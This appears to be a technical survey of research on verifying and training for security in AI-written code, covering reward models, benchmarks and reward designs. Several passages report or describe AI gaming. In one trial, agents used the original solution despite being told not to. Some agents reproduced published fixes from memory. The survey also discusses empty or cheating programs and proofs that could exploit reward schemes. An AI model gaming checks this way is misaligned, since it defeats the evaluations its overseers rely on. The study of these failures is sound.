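AceCodeRM-7B and AceMath-72B are good at recognizing working code but only slightly better than random guessing at recognizing secure code. With 991 pairs, the margin of error is about three points. AceCodeRM-32B, which is larger than AceCodeRM-7B, scored 49.6% on security, about the same as random guessing.

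Paul and colleagues conclude that existing reward models are largely unusable for criteria such as efficiency and security, with scores often no better than random. This is true of the AceCodeRM and AceMath models, but it is too harsh on the other three older models in the table, which scored the safer program higher in about three quarters of the pairs. Athene-70B still scored the vulnerable program higher in more than one pair in five. Its scores might give a human reviewer a helpful hint, but they would be a poor reward for training a model to write secure code.

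Specializing in code gave no advantage on security. CodeScaler-8B did slightly worse than Skywork-V2-8B, a general-purpose model of the same size, and Athene-70B, also general-purpose, did best of all the older models. Themis-0.6B was the worst model in the table at functional correctness, yet it beat all the older models on security, including some more than 100 times its size. Skill at one task is evidently a poor guide to skill at the other, and training examples about security seem to matter more than model size.

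#### How the Themis models were trained

The Themis models start from versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and go through two training stages:

1. The first stage uses more than 110,000 general preferences, about both ordinary text and code, to teach the model what people usually mean by a relevant, helpful or harmless answer.
2. The second stage uses more than 350,000 code preferences covering the five criteria. They come from GitHub commits, programming contests and AI-written programs into which the researchers had introduced errors.

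The training commits are older than the benchmark commits and come from different projects. Both stages use the Bradley-Terry loss with two additions. One keeps the model able to predict the text of the better program, and the other is meant to keep the sum of the two scores near zero.

Most of the examples also include a criterion prompt, an instruction defining what "better" means for that pair, because the right order can depend on the criterion. The safer `read_note` should rank above the original on security but below it on speed, because it does more work per call. In training, 65% of the examples had a prompt for one criterion, 20% had a prompt listing all five, and 15% had none.

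The prompts affected the security score less than the data did. An 8-billion-parameter version trained without the prompts scored 91.9% on security, against 93.3% for the full version. The full version scored 91.4% when given the prompt that lists all five criteria. Removing both the first training stage and the two additions to the loss lowered the score to 89.0%, still far above any of the older models.

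#### Training on functional correctness alone

The best evidence on transfer comes from five further versions of Themis-8B, each trained on code preferences for only one criterion.

| Code preferences used in training | Functional correctness | Security |
|---|---|---|
| All five criteria | 91.8% | 93.3% |
| Functional correctness only | 90.3% | 75.6% |
| Security only | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| Readability and maintainability only | 76.6% | 67.7% |
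| Speed only | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Memory use only | 70.0% | 68.7% |

The model trained only on functional preferences chose the safer program 75.6% of the time. This is much better than chance, so skill at judging functional correctness seems to be of some use for security. But it still preferred the vulnerable program in about a quarter of the pairs, twice as often as the model trained only on security.

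Even the 75.6% may overstate the effect of functional training. Skywork-V2-8B reached 75.0% without any of the Themis data, so a general sense of what good code looks like might be enough for a score in this range. Paul and colleagues don't report the security score of a model that had been through only the first training stage, which would be needed to isolate the contribution of the functional preferences.

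They suggest that functional training transfers because improvements of other kinds often coincide with functional changes. For example, a commit that closes a security hole may also fix an ordinary bug. A model comparing the programs before and after that commit could choose the safer one without detecting the security flaw. It might also learn that developers' fixes tend to add checks, and choose whichever program has more of them. Neither strategy would be reliable on code from an AI system that adds many checks but omits the necessary one.

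Paul and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their claim that functional training transfers better to the other criteria than the reverse. Transfer between function and security was about equal, with the functional model scoring 75.6% on security and the security model scoring 78.7% on functional correctness. The functional model averaged 66.7% across the other four criteria, while the four other models averaged 75.0% on functional correctness.

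Among the four models trained without security preferences, the one trained on functional correctness scored highest on security, by more than six points. It also has the highest overall average of all five models, but that average favors it because more than half of the benchmark's pairs concern functional correctness.

Adding the other criteria to the security preferences also helped. The full model scored six points higher on security than the security-only model, though some of that gain could come from having more training data. A team building a security verifier therefore has reason to keep its functional examples, but not to rely on them alone.

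#### Why 93% overstates the skill of finding flaws

Choosing the safer of two programs is easier than finding a flaw in one. The two programs in a pair often differ mainly in the fix, which shows the model where to look. If it sees both versions of `read_note`, it only has to judge that checking the path is better than not checking it. In practice, it would see only the original and have to notice that the path check is missing. It would also need a threshold for rejecting a program, which pairwise accuracy doesn't test.

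The labels are uncertain as well. For the 769 pairs from GitHub, language models confirmed that the change was a security fix, but nobody ran an attack to show that the earlier version was vulnerable and the later one was not. If those models mainly recognize well-known kinds of flaw, the benchmark will contain too few obscure ones. In another 173 pairs, a language model wrote the fix, which leaves only 49 security pairs from other sources.

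The Themis models also had an advantage over the older ones because the same procedure produced much of their training data and most of the security pairs in the benchmark. Besides learning about security, they may have learned what this procedure tends to select.

The results also do not show how well the security scores would hold up if someone tried to mislead the model. Paul and colleagues tested misleading edits from *Aletheia*, the study of verifiers for contest programs, but those pairs concern functional correctness. On them, Themis-8B was right about 72% to 75% of the time, and Themis-0.6B was at chance, with 50% to 53%. A similar test with security pairs would be valuable because an attacker may control part of the code that a security verifier reads.

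### How often working AI-written code is insecure

How much harm the gap does depends on how much of the working code from AI systems is insecure. To measure this, researchers have to test the same program for both properties. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) writes the useful outcome for a candidate program c as

J(c) = F(c) ∧ S(c)

where F(c) means that c passes all the functional tests, S(c) means that it passes all the security tests, and ∧ means "and". If F and J also stand for the shares of programs with these properties, the share of working programs that are insecure is (F − J)/F. This is also the share of mistakes among the programs that a perfect functional verifier would accept, if the goal is code that both works and is secure.

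#### Single functions

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 32 language models released between 2024 and August 2026. It used CWEval, which has 119 small tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python and covers 31 kinds of weakness. Each task asks for one function that involves an operation with a security risk, but the description doesn't mention security. A functional test suite checks whether the function works, and a separate test runs it on an input designed to trigger the weakness. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, or 380,800 in all.

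Among the newest large models from each developer, the share of all programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since 94% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs worked, about 30% of its working programs were insecure.

In every family of models, the newest version wrote more programs that were both working and secure than the oldest did. But the share of programs that work but are insecure falls only if security improves faster than functionality. Google's large models went from 69% working programs to 94%, and their share of secure working programs rose by about as much, so the share that worked but were insecure barely changed. For OpenAI's models, that share fell from about 30% to 13%, but all of the improvement had come by GPT-5, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not lower it further.

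Path traversal, the flaw in `read_note`, remains common. On the tasks that test for it, all of the newest models except GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro left at least half of their working programs vulnerable. Nearly all models also failed to remove line breaks from text before writing it to a log, which lets an attacker forge log entries. Removing line breaks takes a single step, so lack of programming ability can't explain the failure.

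More capable models can introduce security flaws that weaker models avoid. On one task, older models wrote code that searched for the exact text supplied, while the newest large models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treated the text as a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different strings. This makes the function more flexible, but some regular expressions take an extremely long time to process, so an attacker can tie up the computer by supplying one.

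Santos de Moura and colleagues caution that several weaknesses have only one or two tasks each, so the results for path traversal may not hold for other code. The newer models may also have seen CWEval during training, which would make the progress look larger than it was. *MACGen* (2026) points out that each CWEval task tries to trigger only one vulnerability. A program that passes could therefore be vulnerable to a different attack, and the true share of insecure programs may well be higher than measured.

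How secure a model's code appears also depends on which weaknesses a benchmark tests. *AutoSUIT Bench* (2026) covers 232 kinds of weakness, many more than CWEval, in C/C++, Java and Python. In every language, models passed the functional tests more often than the security tests. They did well on the most prominent weaknesses and worse on less prominent ones, so a benchmark limited to the prominent ones would make the models look safer than they are.

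#### Whole projects: SusVibes

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark SusVibes tests coding agents on larger tasks. It is named after "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and hardly check the code. Its 186 tasks come from real Python projects and cover 79 kinds of weakness. Each is based on a feature that a human developer first wrote with a vulnerability, which somebody later fixed.

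The researchers built each task from that history:

1. They took the version of the project from just before the fix and removed the code for the feature.
2. An AI agent wrote a request for the feature from the vulnerable code, so that the request would not give away the fix.
3. The project's existing tests became the functional tests, and the tests that developers had added with the fix became the security tests.
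4. The researchers ran both sets on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail both, the vulnerable version had to pass only the functional tests, and the fixed version had to pass both.

The vulnerable version in step 4 proves that the functional tests can't detect the flaw, even though each task has an average of about 67 tests.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three agent programs, which gives 12 combinations. The table shows five of them and the average of all 12.

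| Agent program and model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| OpenHands, Claude 4 Sonnet | 53.2% | 11.8% | 78% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3 Pro | 50.5% | 10.8% | 79% |
| Claude Code, Claude 4 Sonnet | 41.4% | 5.9% | 86% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 65% |
| Average of all 12 | 35.3% | 8.4% | 76% |

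Someone who accepted every solution that passed the functional tests would therefore have accepted mostly vulnerable code. The agents had also received a general reminder to consider security.

More specific help made only a modest difference. Telling SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet which kind of weakness to avoid raised the share of tasks with a working and secure solution from 11.8% to 15.1%, but about 73% of its working solutions were still insecure. In another trial, the agent first had to list the weaknesses that might be relevant, and it listed about seven per task. In about 56% of the tasks where its solution worked but was insecure, the agent had already listed the right weakness.

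The rates in SusVibes are much higher than those in CWEval, and neither applies to software in general. SusVibes contains only features that a human developer had already implemented insecurely, in projects averaging 236,000 lines of code. Its security tests may also cause errors, because a test written for one fix may reject a different but equally secure solution. The researchers checked every security test by hand and rewrote those that were too specific, but some may remain.

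The models in the study date from 2025. Figures for newer models come from a public leaderboard based on SusVibes and run by Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools. According to another company's summary of the leaderboard, Uvik's *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a median of 72.9% of solutions worked across 24 combinations of coding tool and model, and a median of 14.8% both worked and were secure. The best security result was 29.0%, for Cursor with Claude Fable 5.

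*Recall, Not Reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Endor Labs had to correct some of its results because agents had reproduced the project's published fix from memory or found traces of it in their working folder. The corrections lowered some security scores, but the gap between working and secure solutions remained.

#### Silent failures in agents' patches

The agents in SusVibes were adding features and might have had no reason to think about security. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) asked agents to fix vulnerabilities. They call a patch a silent failure if it passes the functional checks but leaves a vulnerability in place or adds a new one.

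Seven agent programs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, worked on 150 Python tasks and produced 1,030 valid results. Patches that passed the functional checks then went through two security checks: an automatic scanner and a scoring rule that looks for risky patterns, such as user input reaching a command that runs other programs. The security checks flagged 252 patches, and a manual review confirmed 170 as silent failures.

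| Type of silent failure | What went wrong | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The patch lacks a necessary protection | 82 |
| Introduction | The patch adds a vulnerability that was not there before | 52 |
| Inadequacy | The patch has a protection that an attacker can get around | 36 |

In the most common kind of omission, the agent renamed variables or added a length check but kept the dangerous call it was supposed to replace. In one case, almost the same as `read_note`, a planning agent split a task into reading a file and formatting the response, without mentioning that the file had to be inside a certain folder. A second agent followed the plan and joined the user's input to the folder's path. A third agent approved the result after checking that it did everything in the plan.

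That reviewer was a verifier, and it failed because it checked for functional completeness. In the confirmed cases from teams of agents, reviewing agents rarely flagged the flaw. This doesn't show how often they catch flaws in general, because the confirmed cases would not include flaws that a reviewer caught and the team fixed.

Inadequate protections had the highest average risk score, and they may be the hardest for a verifier to judge because the code appears to address the problem. One agent tried to prevent path traversal by comparing two paths as plain text. Suppose `read_note` only checked that the file's full path begins with `/app/notes`. The path `/app/notes-private/key.txt` also begins that way, so a visitor could still read a private file. A scorer that has learned to prefer programs with more checks would probably reward this check.

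Bai and colleagues argue that better test coverage alone is unlikely to eliminate silent failures, because functional tests don't assess security no matter how many there are. That fits the `read_note` example, where even a test that runs every line passes on the vulnerable version.

The 170 confirmed failures are 16.5% of the valid results, but this is not an estimate of how common silent failures are. The researchers chose some tasks because they expected a certain kind of failure, and the two security checks could have missed some failures. The functional checks may also have been weak for some tasks. About half of the tasks come from SecurityEval, a dataset with no reference solutions, which makes good unit tests hard to write. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and a current model would probably leave fewer dangerous calls in place.

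### Code that is secure because it does nothing

A verifier that checks only security has the opposite weakness. An empty function can't leak a file, so it passes every security test.

Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, found that this happens in practice. In one example, a model wrote a function to create files in a given folder. It passed all its unit tests but used the folder's name without checking it, which the researchers class as path traversal. They then applied CodeGuard+, which steers a model towards secure code as it writes. The new version had no vulnerability, but only because it contained just the import lines and the function's first line, so it couldn't create any files.

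Such failures stay hidden when researchers measure security on one set of tasks and functionality on another, as most earlier studies of methods for making code more secure did. When Dai and colleagues measured both on the same code, several of these methods did worse than the unmodified model, in many cases by more than 50%.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for three such methods on 180 Python tasks. Between 37% and 60% of the programs that counted as secure did not work. The paper also reports that static analysers, which search a program's text for known insecure patterns, overestimated security by a factor of 7 to 21. The true overestimate is probably smaller, because a program was acceptable only if it passed two analysers, a language model's review and the unit tests, so a single false alarm was enough to reject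 a good program.

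## How to train and test for security directly

The obvious way to teach a verifier about security is to train it on code labelled secure or vulnerable. Such examples helped the Themis models choose the safer of two programs, but the labels for judging a single program have often been unreliable.

### PrimeVul

Most security datasets come from the history of open-source projects. The usual method was to find commits that fixed a vulnerability and label the earlier version of every function they changed as vulnerable. But these commits often change harmless functions too, such as one that calls the repaired function and has to pass it a new argument. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, a popular dataset of C and C++ code, really were. In three similar datasets, the share was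 between 48% and 60%.

In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in the test set had exact copies in the training set. Random splitting was also a problem because a model could train on the fixed version of a function and then be tested on the older, vulnerable version.

Their own dataset, PrimeVul, addresses these problems in four steps:

1. Merge the four older datasets and remove duplicates, including copies that differ only in spacing.
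2. Label a function vulnerable only if it is the only function that a security commit changed, or if the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database points to it.
3. Split the data by date, with the oldest 80% for training and the newest 10% for testing.
4. Pair vulnerable functions with their fixed versions where the two share at least 80% of their text.

This produced 6,968 vulnerable functions, 228,800 harmless ones and 5,480 pairs. When checked by hand, 86% to 92% of the "vulnerable" labels were correct, depending on the labelling rule.

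Ding and colleagues then fine-tuned five code models on each dataset. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) and recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
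|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, 60 million parameters | 64.9% | 5.8% | 19.7% |
| CodeBERT, 125 million | 62.9% | 4.5% | 20.9% |
| UniXcoder, 125 million | 65.5% | 1.9% | 21.4% |
| StarCoder2, 7 billion | 68.3% | 3.1% | 18.1% |
| CodeGen2.5, 7 billion | 67.3% | 1.9% | 19.6% |

The best-known result is StarCoder2's fall from 68.3% to 3.1%. Flagging every one of PrimeVul's 25,911 test functions, of which only 695 are vulnerable, would score higher, at 5.2%. The last column is a fairer measure of what fine-tuning can achieve, because those models were fine-tuned on the cleaner labels. They did much better, but still poorly, and the large models did no better than the small ones.

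The cleaner labels also make vulnerable functions rarer, which lowers F1 even for a model of the same skill. But results look no better on measures that allow for this. When Ding and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 0.5% of harmless functions were flagged, the models trained on PrimeVul missed about nine in ten vulnerabilities. Their accuracy was about 97%, slightly lower than if they had called every function harmless.

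#### Why the scores fell

Wrong labels and duplicates explain much of the high score on BigVul. If three quarters of the functions labelled vulnerable are harmless, a model that predicts the labels well has mostly learned to recognise code that security commits tend to change.

Missing context explains part of the low score on PrimeVul. The text of `read_note`, for instance, doesn't show who chooses the file name. Ding and colleagues suggest that judging a single function may be impossible, even for a person.

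The models also seem to rely on surface cues, such as the general look of risky code. The pairs test for this because a vulnerable function and its fixed version look almost the same. StarCoder2 labelled both functions correctly in only 2.3% of the pairs and labelled both harmless in 88.3%. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step but not fine-tuned, labelled both correctly in 12.9% and both vulnerable in 54.3%.

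Ding and colleagues point out that random guessing does better, labelling both functions correctly in about 23% of pairs. This comparison slightly understates GPT-4's ability, because random guesses give the two functions different labels half of the time, while GPT-4 did so in only 21% of pairs. When GPT-4 did give them different labels, it was right about 61% of the time. This suggests a slight ability to recognise a fix, though far too little to rely on.

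Raising the training penalty for missing a vulnerability made little difference, as did training the model to push its internal representations of vulnerable and harmless functions further apart.

### What frontier agents can find

The PrimeVul results come from models from 2024 or earlier that read one function and gave an answer. They don't apply to the agents of late 2026, which can search a whole project, run it and try an attack.

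*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026) tested eleven such agents on 250 tasks covering 185 kinds of weakness in eight programming languages. Each task is a real open-source project into which the researchers inserted new vulnerabilities. The agent receives the project and a description of its threat model, but is not told the type, location or number of the flaws. It has an hour to find and repair them without internet access. A repair counts only if it blocks the researchers' attacks and the project's functional tests still pass.

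| Agent's model | Tasks solved per attempt | Solved at least once in four attempts | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |
| GLM 5.3 (lowest score) | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 |

These are strong results for a search without hints, and at four cents an attempt, a team could afford to run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on every change. The scores may also undercount the flaws the agents found, because an attempt counts as a failure if the agent finds the flaw but fails to repair it, or if a model's safety filter refuses the task.

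The flaws are artificial, however. Inserting them ensures that no agent can recall a published fix, but real flaws have survived the developers' own reviews and may be harder to spot. The task was also explicitly a security audit. On average, the agents did worst on trust boundaries and request handling, where they solved 44.7% of the tasks, and on authentication and login sessions, where they solved 46.5%.

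Every project in the benchmark contains a vulnerability, so an agent never has to conclude that the code is fine. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, which is its biggest gap for judging a verifier.

### How many alarms are real

False alarms matter more in security than in ordinary testing because few code changes introduce a vulnerability. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are vulnerable, and a verifier flags 70% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. It flags 14 vulnerable changes and 98 harmless ones, so only one in eight alarms is real. The other 888 changes pass, including six vulnerable ones.

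Lowering the false-alarm rate helps a lot, if the verifier still detects 70%:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 12.5% |
| 1% | about 10 | 59% |
| 0.5% | about 5 | 74% |

A stricter threshold usually reduces detections as well as false alarms. The fine-tuned models in the PrimeVul study met the 0.5% limit on false alarms only by missing about nine in ten vulnerabilities. At those rates, they would find about two of the 20 vulnerable changes and raise about five false alarms.

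An auditing agent can reduce the work that false alarms create for developers by supplying a working attack. A developer can then run the attack instead of studying the code to decide whether the alarm is justified.

### Tests that carry out an attack

An executable security test builds such an attack into the test suite. For `read_note`, it can place a secret file outside the notes folder and try to read it:

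```python
def test_no_escape():
    with open("passwords.txt", "w") as f:
        f.write("secret")
    try:
        leaked = read_note("../passwords.txt")
    except Exception:
        leaked = None
    assert leaked != "secret"
```

As in SusVibes, a developer checks that such a test is valid by running it, together with the functional tests, on a version of the program with the flaw and on a fixed version:

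| | Vulnerable version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Functional tests | pass | pass |
| Security test | fails | passes |

The functional tests would already detect the problem if they failed on the vulnerable version, and a failure on the fixed version would mean the fix had broken something.

The test checks for the effect of the attack rather than a particular defence. A test that required a `ValueError` would also give the right results on the two versions of `read_note` in this report, but it would reject an equally safe version that returned an empty string.

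#### Last Secure Code Benchmark

Tests taken from existing datasets often fall short of this standard. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that many security tests in a public collection of vulnerabilities searched the source code for words from the official fix. A program could pass some of these tests with the flaw still in place if someone added the right comment.

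Security experts and an AI agent therefore rewrote both suites for 226 vulnerabilities so that each security test attacks the running program. Of the 226 rebuilt pairs, 215 gave the four results in the table above. As a control, the researchers pasted the lines of the fix into the vulnerable program as comments. The security tests had to fail on this version too, to show that they respond to the program's behavior rather than its text.

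The finished benchmark uses 150 vulnerabilities, including some that the experts drew from their companies' own code. Each vulnerability becomes three tasks, in which an agent writes a function, a file or a larger part of the project. The task descriptions never mention security. Six frontier agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but working and secure code on only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the best result.

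In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a Java class that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks, used them to find and fix a bug, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four security tests because it read the uploaded text with a default loader that can create an object of any Java class named in the text. Its own checks did not cover this attack. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted loader and passed the security tests.

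The agents did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of their attempts both worked and were secure. A careful programmer adds the necessary checks without being told to, such as making sure that an index lies within an array. The agents almost never succeeded when the defence depended on an unstated policy. The figure was 0.7% for flaws that expose private information and 2.4% for flaws that let an attacker choose where the server sends requests.

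Wu and colleagues then added one sentence to the task descriptions, asking for code that is secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the four models, the reminder had a large effect with almost no loss of functionality. These models can evidently write more secure code than they do when nobody mentions security, so it is worth including such a sentence whenever one uses a coding agent. But the two policy-dependent kinds of flaw stayed near the bottom, and most of the code was still insecure or didn't work.

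As with SusVibes, the scores don't estimate how much ordinary AI-written code is insecure. The researchers also deliberately favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects.

#### AuraForge

Writing security tests by hand is too slow to produce training data for many projects. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) uses an AI agent to write them from past vulnerability fixes. The agent first states an effect that must never occur, such as a visitor reading a file outside the permitted folder. It then lists attacks that vary in entry point, encoding and path through the code, and writes tests that check whether each attack succeeds. A test suite is acceptable only if it runs without errors on both the vulnerable and fixed versions of the code and contains at least one test that fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one.

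The researchers compared these tests with tests that developers had written for the same vulnerabilities. They used 2,450 working solutions that AI agents had written for 347 tasks. Of these solutions, 635 were secure and 1,815 were vulnerable.

| | Developers' tests | AuraForge's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable solutions rejected | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Secure solutions rejected (false alarms) | 16.7% | 2.8% |

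Most false alarms from the developers' tests occurred because a test required a detail of the original fix. The developers' tests rejected every secure solution on 33 of the 183 tasks that had at least one, while AuraForge's tests did so on four.

Both detection rates are probably too high. When the two suites agreed, as they did on 93% of the solutions, Wang and colleagues treated the shared verdict as correct. They ran separate attacks only where the suites disagreed. A solution whose only vulnerability is one that neither suite tests for therefore counts as secure.

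Correcting for false alarms and missed vulnerabilities barely changes SusVibes's estimate of how often agents' working solutions are secure, if its tests err as often as those in the AuraForge comparison. SusVibes uses developers' tests, which accepted about 24% of the working solutions on average. On the Python tasks in the AuraForge comparison, developers' tests rejected 12.8% of secure solutions and accepted 3.8% of vulnerable ones. With these error rates, the correction formula for base rates gives (0.24 − 0.038) / (1 − 0.128 − 0.038), so about 24% of the working solutions would actually be secure, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The SusVibes researchers also revised their tests by hand, so the true error rates may be lower.

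#### Training on the tests

Wang and colleagues used their tests to select training examples. They had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempt the tasks, then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on the attempts that passed both the functional and the security tests. They trained another copy on attempts selected with the developers' tests, which exist for only some of the 679 tasks.

| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | SusVibes: works | SusVibes: works and is secure | JavaScript and TypeScript: works | JavaScript and TypeScript: works and is secure |
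|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 2.1% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Developers' tests | 22.0% | 4.8% | 32.9% | 6.1% |
| AuraForge's tests | 28.0% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 8.5% |

Both kinds of training helped, but they mostly taught the model to write code that works. On SusVibes, training with AuraForge's tests raised the number of working solutions from 24 to 52, while the share of those that were secure rose from 17% (4 of 24) to 21% (11 of 52). GPT-5.6 Sol solved 21.5% of these tasks securely without such training.

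Wang and colleagues conclude that their tests provide better training than the developers' tests. This is plausible because the developers' tests reject many secure solutions, but the evidence is weak. The difference in secure solutions is two tasks out of 186 on SusVibes and two out of 82 on the other set. The AuraForge copy also learned from a wider range of tasks, so some of its lead could come from having more data.

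Security training needs the same protection against gaming as functional training. In an earlier trial on SusVibes, agents could still see the project's history and reach the internet. They found and used the original solution in 16% of 5,174 runs, although they had been told not to. Wang and colleagues removed the history and local copies of the solution before collecting training examples.

### Rewards from scanners and teacher models

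A static analyser is cheaper to use than an attack because it doesn't run the program. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, used one called Bandit in the reward for a model with 1.3 billion parameters:

reward = 0.6 × functional score + 0.4 × security score

The security score is 1 when Bandit finds nothing. In a pilot evaluation of four versions of the model on 20 programming problems, Bandit found nothing in any program, so every security score was 1.

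Reinforcement learning depends on differences between rewards, so a security score that adds 0.4 to every reward can't teach a model anything. Sijwali and Saha didn't train a version without the security score, so its effect during training is unknown. But contest-style problems rarely involve files, passwords or web requests, so Bandit has little to detect.

The programs were also clean partly because they did so little. Depending on the version, 15% to 60% of them were valid Python, and only one program passed any tests. An empty program would earn 0.64 out of 1, because it gets the full security score and partial credit for running without an error. Better-chosen tasks would give the scanner more to find, but the model could then learn to avoid the patterns Bandit detects without writing more secure code. Static analysers greatly overestimated security in the study by Tessa and colleagues.

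#### Rewards for single tokens

Giving one reward to a whole program doesn't tell the model which part was good or bad, and a vulnerability may depend on a single line. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, had a teacher model mark the tokens that make a program secure. In the safer `read_note`, these might be the tokens of the line that compares the two paths. Each token then receives

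reward = r + α (if the teacher marked it) − P/L (if the program is vulnerable)

where r comes from an ordinary reward model, α is a fixed bonus, P is a penalty that grows with the number and severity of the vulnerabilities, and L is the number of tokens in the program. Only the bonus is specific to a token. The penalty falls equally on the whole program, so the model still has to work out which line caused it.

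The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters, which they first fine-tuned on examples derived from PrimeVul. The share of programs that were both working and secure rose from 28.9% to 38.5% on the C and C++ tasks in CWEval, and from 45.0% to 54.2% on the Python tasks. With standard reinforcement learning, the shares were 26.9% and 45.8%, respectively.

The gain over standard reinforcement learning suggests that local rewards help, but the test is small. The percentages for C and C++ are consistent with a set of 52 tasks, on which the improvement over the original model would be five tasks. The approach also depends heavily on the teacher, because the model can exploit the teacher's systematic errors. If the teacher overlooks a type of flaw, the model gets no penalty for it, and if the teacher marks tokens that only look protective, the model is rewarded for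 writing more of them.

### Comparing a patch with the original program

A security patch can block an attack by breaking the feature. For example, a version of `read_note` that refuses every name passes `test_no_escape`, and the project's other tests might not cover the function. *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) proposes using the vulnerable program as a reference. The patched program should behave differently on the input that triggers the vulnerability and the same on inputs that the original handled without crashing.

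In one example, a program reads a number from a name and uses it as a position in an array without checking that the position exists, so it can crash. The developer's patch adds the check. An incorrect patch accidentally reverses a condition and rejects every valid name. This patch stops the crash and passes the project's tests, but when given an ordinary name, the original program creates a file and the incorrectly patched one doesn't.

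Sarker and Lahiri collected 251 patches that stopped a crash but changed other behaviour. Their method raised the share of these patches detected from 6% to 64%. A variant that uses a language model to search for inputs that expose the changes detected 79%, although such a model can also flag differences that don't exist.

These figures cover only detection. The method also raises false alarms, because developers sometimes deliberately change a program's behaviour on harmless inputs, and it flags those correct patches too. Sarker and Lahiri therefore treat a difference in behaviour as a reason for a developer to look at the input, not as proof of a mistake.

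The method also relies on crashes to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. This suits the memory errors in the dataset, but a path traversal attack such as `read_note("../passwords.txt")` doesn't crash. The comparison would treat it as an ordinary request and flag the correct fix for refusing it. The method would need a different definition of harm to work on path traversal.

### Proof checkers

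Tests and comparisons cover only the inputs that somebody runs. A proof checker can establish that a program satisfies a specification on every input, as a safety property requires. The programmer states what must be true before and after a function runs. The proof checker turns this into a list of logical claims, called proof obligations, and tries to prove each one. Programmers often have to add annotations, such as a statement that remains true each time a loop repeats.

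For the shipping function, the specification could be that the result is 0 when the total is at least 50, and 5 otherwise. A proof checker would reject the version with `total > 50` even if nobody had thought to test 50.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, used proof checkers as a source of rewards. The model receives a fixed specification and writes both the program and its annotations, mainly in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and in Python with a proof checker called Nagini. A reward only for complete proofs would give most early attempts the same score, so the researchers reward the weighted share of obligations that the program satisfies. Two further checks look for cheating, which could mean weakening the specification or telling the proof checker to assume a claim. The scores put honest work first:

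| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should prove | −2 or lower |

Training with partial credit raised the model's success rate at writing code with a complete proof from 66.1% to 93.5% on new Dafny programs. A model trained under the same settings with a pass-or-fail reward reached 71.0%. On SWE-Proof, which is based on real issues from Python projects, the partial-credit model's rate rose from 56.3% to 100%.

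The trained models also improved on three sets of problems that Ma and colleagues had kept out of training. One set uses Rust and a proof checker that were both absent from training. The improvement is good evidence that skill at writing proofs transfers between formal languages. But all three sets are versions of HumanEval's short problems, so they provide little evidence about transfer to large programs.

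The proofs also don't show that the specification is right. If the specification wrongly limits free shipping to totals above 50, the proof checker will accept the faulty function. It will also accept the insecure `read_note` unless the specification says that the function must never open a file outside the notes folder. Checking that the model hasn't altered the specification won't reveal requirements that were missing from the start.

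A proof may also cover something other than the code in use. In SWE-Proof, it applies to a separate Python program that models the behaviour required by the issue, so the 100% figure covers only those programs. When the agent also had to write the real change to the project, training raised the share of issues that passed the project's hidden tests from 59.6% to 72.5%.

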